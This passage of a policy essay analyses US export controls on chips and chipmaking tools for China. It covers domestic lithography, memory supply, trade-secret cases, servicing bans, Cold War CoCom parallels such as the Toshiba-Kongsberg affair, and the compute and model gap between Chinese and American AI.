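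China is closer to making its own immersion machines. In *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (July 2026), Potkin reported that the state-owned company Aishengna had started making them, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. The first machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing, and Aishengna has published no figures for speed or alignment. Tom's Hardware reported that late deliveries of Japanese parts had limited output to five, so export controls could also limit production of the new machines.

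A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five test machines aren't commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right, but twenty working machines in 2027 would suggest its date was too late.

### Memory stacks and a notebook

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of ordinary memory dies joined by thousands of tiny copper columns that run through the silicon. One failed die ruins the whole stack, so small failure rates compound. In a stack of eight, if each die has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the process, 85 per cent of stacks work, but if the chance is 95 per cent, only 66 per cent do.

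Chinese companies stocked up on high-bandwidth memory before the American ban of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that they had about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. It also reported that some memory had arrived attached to cheap processors that the buyer could remove, taking advantage of the exemption for memory already mounted on a chip.

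The House committee cites a forecast that output of Huawei's Ascend chips could fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory stayed scarce. According to IDC, Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of the year alone, so either its memory stockpile lasted longer than expected or new memory replaced it. Huawei says the Ascend 950 uses memory it designed itself, but it has not said which factory makes that memory.

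CXMT is the most likely large-scale Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory. It is the country's leading maker of DRAM, the type of memory inside the stacks, and it planned to expand into making the stacks themselves. At the time of the House report, BIS had left CXMT off the Entity List, although other rules restricted what it could buy for its advanced production. Four of the five big toolmakers counted CXMT among their main Chinese customers, and all five sold to another company with the same ultimate owner.

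South Korean prosecutors say that CXMT also got Samsung's process. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to CXMT. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung executives. They allege that one former researcher copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which would have left no trace on Samsung's computers.

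A process recipe gives the temperatures, gases and times for each step. Erfurt's engineers had no recipe when they copied the MicroVAX processor. If the allegations are right, CXMT had both a recipe and modern foreign machines to run it on. A recipe would help SMIC much less with a process that needs EUV.

In another case, made public in 2023, South Korean prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive of using stolen plans to try to build a copy of a Samsung memory factory in China. The project failed after its main investor withdrew. Anyone with stolen plans still needs toolmakers willing to install the machines and billions of dollars to buy them.

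### When the maker stops servicing

According to the American Enterprise Institute, an immersion machine needs specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work in China. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that the rules let ASML do basic maintenance there but not major upgrades.

If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, their owners could keep them running for a time by drawing on spare parts, hiring former ASML technicians, buying second-hand components and stripping some machines to repair others. Chinese factories have already begun to prepare for this with third-party engineers and grey-market parts. Before the machines stopped working, their alignment would probably drift and more dies would fail. Advanced chips would be the most sensitive to this because multipatterning needs the tightest alignment.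 But SMIC could reserve its best machines for them, and a few dozen out of 343 would be plenty for Ascends. The loss of servicing might hurt China's makers of ordinary chips, who need hundreds of machines, more than Huawei.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union bought advanced milling machinery from Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg and used it to make quieter submarine propellers, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts. A milling machine can stay useful for decades with spare parts and a good mechanic. But an EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, some with only one supplier in the world, so its owner would depend much more on the maker.

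A ban on servicing may come soon. The MATCH Act, as introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to five leading Chinese companies and servicing the ones they already have. It would also give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reported on 9 December that the negotiated annual defence bill included the act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Both houses still had to vote on the bill.

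### Do controls speed up China's toolmakers?

Critics argue that the controls push Chinese factories towards Chinese suppliers. The domestic share of these factories' equipment purchases rose from about 10 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2025. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, took in 6 billion yuan in all of 2020 and 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Since the end of 2025 China has required factories to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines domestically. Factory managers once had no reason to risk untested Chinese machines, but now they must follow this rule and they fear losing their foreign suppliers.

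However, China wanted its own tools before the controls. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, included targets for immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Chinese firms have also gained the most in etching and deposition, where they could still buy many foreign machines to use and study, and the least in lithography, where the controls are strictest. Lithography is harder, which may explain the whole difference, but the pattern does not suggest that a ban alone produces a replacement.

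The evidence for delay is strongest in lithography. The Dutch ban on EUV exports dates from 2019, and no Chinese machine had printed a chip with EUV light by August 2026. CNAS (2025) credits the ban with forcing China into years of costly reverse engineering. China also missed its 2025 target for immersion machines. The first production models came a year later and were only for testing. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to stockpiled ASML machines, not Chinese ones. The House committee found that Chinese capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little after 2020, and Reuters' sources in the Chinese programme said that the controls had slowed it.

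Chinese industry leaders don't seem to think the controls have helped them. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking for national consolidation, so they had a reason to stress the industry's weaknesses.

Export controls seem to have sped up China's development of etching and deposition machines, which were already fairly good, while delaying advanced chips that depend on lithography. The danger for Washington is that the Chinese machines become good enough before the delay has been of much use. ASML, Lam and Applied would then have permanently lost a large customer in exchange for setting China back some years.

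## How far do the Cold War conditions match today's?

CoCom's members also gave up sales to hold back a rival, and scholars still disagree about what the embargo achieved. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, argue that it leaked badly and that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy couldn't absorb the technology it obtained. China is getting banned technology and can use it well, a combination they call "the worst of both worlds". They suspect that scarcity may even be speeding up Chinese innovation.

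An embargo can push its target to make the embargoed goods itself. In the early 1960s Western governments tried to keep steel pipe from the Soviet Union, which needed it for the Friendship oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. The pipeline went ahead after only a short delay, and according to *How the US Could Lose a Tech Cold War*, the dispute persuaded Moscow to make its own pipe.

In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Oskar Galeev and Girish Sastry describe the same leaks and still conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Some contemporary judgements support them. The economist Philip Hanson thought that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno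 cite both men and accept that controls plausibly helped. But Hanson's judgement was tentative, and Mountain was assessing his own department's work.

The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet collectors had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. That is hard to reconcile with Mountain's figure, unless he meant only the part of the lead produced by the controls. If the Pentagon was right, the United States was still well ahead after a decade of leaks. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, makes a similarly modest case about China, arguing that controls can delay it but can't secure lasting American leadership.

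Other writers think the comparison is misleading. Marks (2023) calls today's problem far more complex than CoCom's because China is deeply integrated into the world economy. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, accepts that export controls may have been enough in the past but questions whether they will work against a more innovative rival.

### Samples and bulk

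A single VAX was worth smuggling because engineers could take it apart and measure it, and a few more could help a design bureau lay out its chips. But the smuggled VAXes made up a small share of Soviet computing power. The Pentagon counted seven large ones in the whole 1983 consignment, while Soviet officials hoped to make 1,000 minicomputers a year. A VAX was faster than those minicomputers, but seven could not have changed the total much.

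People who smuggle AI chips want them for their arithmetic, and they need a lot of it. The 130 servers in the Taiwanese case held eight B300 chips each, or 1,040 in total, and the 74 servers that ABC News reported as delivered held 592. A B300 does about 2.5 to 3.4 times as much arithmetic as an H100, depending on the number format. The table compares these chips with Colossus 2, an American data centre whose chips belong to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. It holds the equivalent of about 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

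| Hardware | H100 equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 74 servers delivered in the Taiwanese case | 1,500 to 2,000 | about 0.1% |
| All 130 servers in that case | 2,600 to 3,500 | about 0.2% |
| The cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 | about 2,000 | about 0.1% |
| All chips smuggled in 2024–25, median estimate | 660,000 | about 45% |

A scheme that brought nine people to court therefore delivered the equivalent of about a thousandth of one American data centre. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that the company was approaching 1.44 million chips in operation. SpaceXAI was adding more chips in one year than smugglers are thought to have taken to China in two.

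Even so, 74 servers have roughly the computing power that DeepSeek used for V3, so one successful scheme could equip a lab to train a model of that quality, though not one that matches the largest American models of late 2026. Several companies, including SpaceXAI and Anthropic, share Colossus 2, so those models aren't trained on all of it. The total number of smuggled chips is large, but they are spread among dozens of buyers, and chips in different cities are of limited use for training one model.

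Chipmaking tools fit the Cold War pattern more closely than chips do, because one machine can print millions of chips. Half a dozen of the immersion lithography machines that China already owns could, on paper, print all the Ascend dies Huawei needs in a year. Smuggled chips add computing power roughly in proportion to their number, so every shipment American agents stop helps. But if they stop nine lithography machines and miss the tenth, the buyer may still get most of what it wanted.

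### Copying at the present pace

DEC kept the VAX architecture for so long that a late copy was still useful. The K 1840, a copy that appeared eleven years after the original, was slow but still ran programs that Western customers were using.

Nvidia replaces its chips faster than Western computer makers replaced their machines during the Cold War. The B200 came about two years after the H100, with about 2.5 times its processing performance on BIS's measure. Eastern Bloc teams took two to four years to copy a computer once they started. A Chinese team that took as long to copy a chip, and had a factory able to make it, would finish one or two generations behind Nvidia.

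If each generation of chips continues to do 2.5 times as much work as the last, a chip three to four years behind does a quarter to a sixth as much as the newest one. Huawei's gap is already about that large. Its Ascend 950 does about half as much as an H100, and so about a fifth as much as a B200.

A lab can make up for slow chips by using more of them. Robert Atkinson, a technology analyst quoted by Lind and Mastanduno, says using older chips "just makes it more expensive" and takes more energy, which Chinese companies are happy to accept. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese developer Z.ai had built the site using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Z.ai also runs several clusters of 10,000 Chinese chips.

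Other Chinese labs can only follow if they can get enough chips, and Huawei's 2026 output has less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. An East German factory could manage with a slow VAX because it wasn't competing to finish calculations first. An AI lab competes with rivals whose hardware improves every year, so a delay of the same length hurts it more.

### An economy that can use what it gets

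The Soviet Union was bad at using what it obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee competing for the same IBM computer and sometimes outbidding one another. Lind and Mastanduno describe chemical plant managers who made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning it three times anticlockwise. A manager who followed such instructions exactly could not be blamed if something went wrong.

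Chinese companies compete for customers and have often improved on what they learned from foreigners. They now supply about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. They can also hire foreign specialists the Soviet Union could not. Chinese recruiters have attracted specialists from ASML and TSMC, while Galeev and Sastry name only two exceptions to the Soviet shortage of foreign computer talent, the American engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant.

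Solar cells and batteries, however, show only that Chinese companies absorb technology well when they can get it, because foreign firms were willing to sell China the know-how and machines for both. They are weaker evidence that China can replace a machine nobody will sell it. China has spent seven years without EUV machines and still can't print a chip with EUV light, despite having the money, the engineers and a huge market.

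China has also repeated some of the Soviet Union's waste. Galeev and Sastry compare the quarrels between Soviet ministries with the inefficient stockpiling of AI chips by Chinese companies and local governments, though they note that Beijing is trying to coordinate purchases better.

The economic difference probably matters most for how well the embargoed country can retaliate. Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, made up at most 10 per cent of the CoCom members' trade, and the Soviet Union had little it could have traded for a VAX computer. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and some other minerals that electronics firms need, and has restricted their export several times. By August 2025 the Trump administration had again allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip and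 chip design software, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals.

### Toshiba's milling machines

CoCom's allies shared rules, an enemy and weekly meetings, but some of them still broke the rules. The worst case began in the 1970s, when the spy John Walker told the KGB how easily the United States could track Soviet submarines. Soviet designers started work on quieter ones, but to make the propellers they needed milling machines more precise than Soviet industry could build.

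In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan supplied the machines, and Norway's state-owned arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. According to The Insider, the paperwork listed a civilian factory as the recipient, and the goods travelled through Hamburg and Vienna to Riga and Leningrad. Galeev and Sastry report that Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and that Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian goods as spare parts. They also write that the suppliers kept adjusting the software in the Soviet plant until 1984.

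Toshiba had at first turned the Soviet buyers down. Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. One member's failure to follow the rules had given a company in another member country a reason to break them. France later defended its sale by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

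The affair became public in 1987. Toshiba had earned about $17 million from the deal and Kongsberg about $10 million. American estimates put the damage at more than $10 billion, and others went as high as $30 billion. These estimates are uncertain because they differ by a factor of three and because the Soviet Union had begun making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

The punishments varied. Norway broke up Kongsberg and kept only its military division under state ownership. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, considers the Japanese courts' penalty trivial for a company with annual revenues of $17 billion. The Insider reports a fine of $100 million, which is hard to reconcile with Bown's account and is probably wrong. The US government was much angrier than Japan's. Galeev and Sastry say it imposed sanctions on Kongsberg and banned imports of Toshiba's products,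 though The Insider mentions only a threat of an import ban.

They also point out that the Toshiba-Kongsberg case was the only evasion case to bring a strong American policy response, and think rivalry with Japanese industry was part of the reason. Norwegian investigators found that Japanese and European companies had been supplying restricted equipment since the mid-1970s, so Toshiba and Kongsberg were unusual mainly in being caught and punished.

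Today's allies have less need to break the rules, because their export rules allow more. Dutch and Japanese law mostly permitted ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to Chinese companies that the United States had restricted. Under CoCom, any member could block another member's sale. The United States now has to persuade each government separately, which gives Chinese buyers time to stock up.

### Consensus or pressure

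On the other hand, the US government has more power over foreign companies than it had in 1987. It punished Toshiba and Kongsberg with trade sanctions. Today BIS can also fine a foreign chipmaker directly, because almost every chip factory in the world uses American tools or design software. Any US penalty against TSMC for supplying Huawei's dies would not depend on a Taiwanese court.

The United States tried a weaker form of this pressure in the 1980s. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions that also applied to European firms supplying a Soviet pipeline. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to carry out the contracts anyway. By then, Bown writes, the allies had technology firms of their own and wanted a shorter list of banned goods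 than the Americans did.

ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* attributes CoCom's survival to the allies' trust in American security guarantees and institutions, and contrasts that trust with today's fraying alliances. CoCom's members also faced a Soviet army in Europe, while the Netherlands faces no comparable threat from China. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to restrict chipmaking tools only "under significant duress".

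Pressure can work for years without trust, but it gives foreign firms a reason to remove American parts from their products. Lind and Mastanduno point to American satellite makers, whose share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005 under strict controls. European competitors were improving anyway, which probably explains some of that fall.

Marks believes the United States should lead a new CoCom with effective enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno advise against one, because a formal body would make countries such as South Korea choose openly between Washington and their largest customer, and some might refuse. The disagreement matters less for lithography, because three governments control nearly all the important suppliers and could agree on common dates and lists without creating a seventeen-member committee.

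### How far behind are Chinese AI models?

Estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models have changed a good deal during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6 per cent behind in June, compared with 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The gap narrowed partly because a model from Z.ai had reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself.

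In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend that Bloomberg Intelligence found. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

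The latest assessment is more pessimistic. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* on 27 November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. He blamed export controls, Chinese chip technology that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). This is a warning about the future, so it does not contradict the other figures.

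Percentages are a poor way to express the gap. Test scores have a maximum, so leading models tend to bunch near the top, and a 3-point difference may reflect a few very hard problems or noise. Months are easier to interpret, but the estimate depends on the task and on which models the testers include. Public rankings also leave out models that companies are still testing privately.

Chinese AI models trail American ones by months, while Chinese chips trail by years. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, not far from the four to six years by which the CIA estimated Soviet microprocessors trailed American ones in late 1984. The much smaller lag in models needs an explanation.

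Part of the explanation is that Chinese labs don't rely on Chinese chips. They train on Nvidia hardware that they bought legally, stockpiled, rented or had smuggled in, so the gap in models reflects the controls as officials actually enforced them. Distillation explains some of the rest, because a lab that trains on an American model's answers can skip part of the work that produced them and needs fewer chips. Chinese engineers have also found ways to train models with less computing and have published many of them, which helps American labs too.

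Rankings also don't measure much of what chips are used for, so a small gap in scores can coexist with a serious shortage. A lab that is short of chips may produce one excellent model and then struggle to serve it to millions of users or to run enough experiments for the next one. No one can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, either. They might be level or ahead, or just as far behind for other reasons, such as less money.

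Computing power is closer to what the controls restrict. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compared the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. They projected the ratio under two American policies. In one, the United States makes deals with China and steers Chinese customers towards American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces the rules on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

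| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column. But Lind and Mastanduno suspect that controls push China to build faster. If they are right, the 2030 comparison should be between deals with slow Chinese growth and strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth. The ratio is 5 to 1 in both cases, so strict enforcement would not increase the US lead in 2030, though it would make the lead much larger in 2027.

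How much that early lead is worth depends on how AI develops in the meantime. Some, including Anthropic, expect AI systems to start building their successors without human help, and think that whoever has the most computing power then could pull decisively ahead. They also argue that American labs can slow down for safety only if China does too. Jensen Huang and others expect a more gradual process, in which a few years of extra computing power would give a temporary commercial advantage. Goujon and Reynolds write that AI can't yet build its successors without human help, but may be close to doing so.
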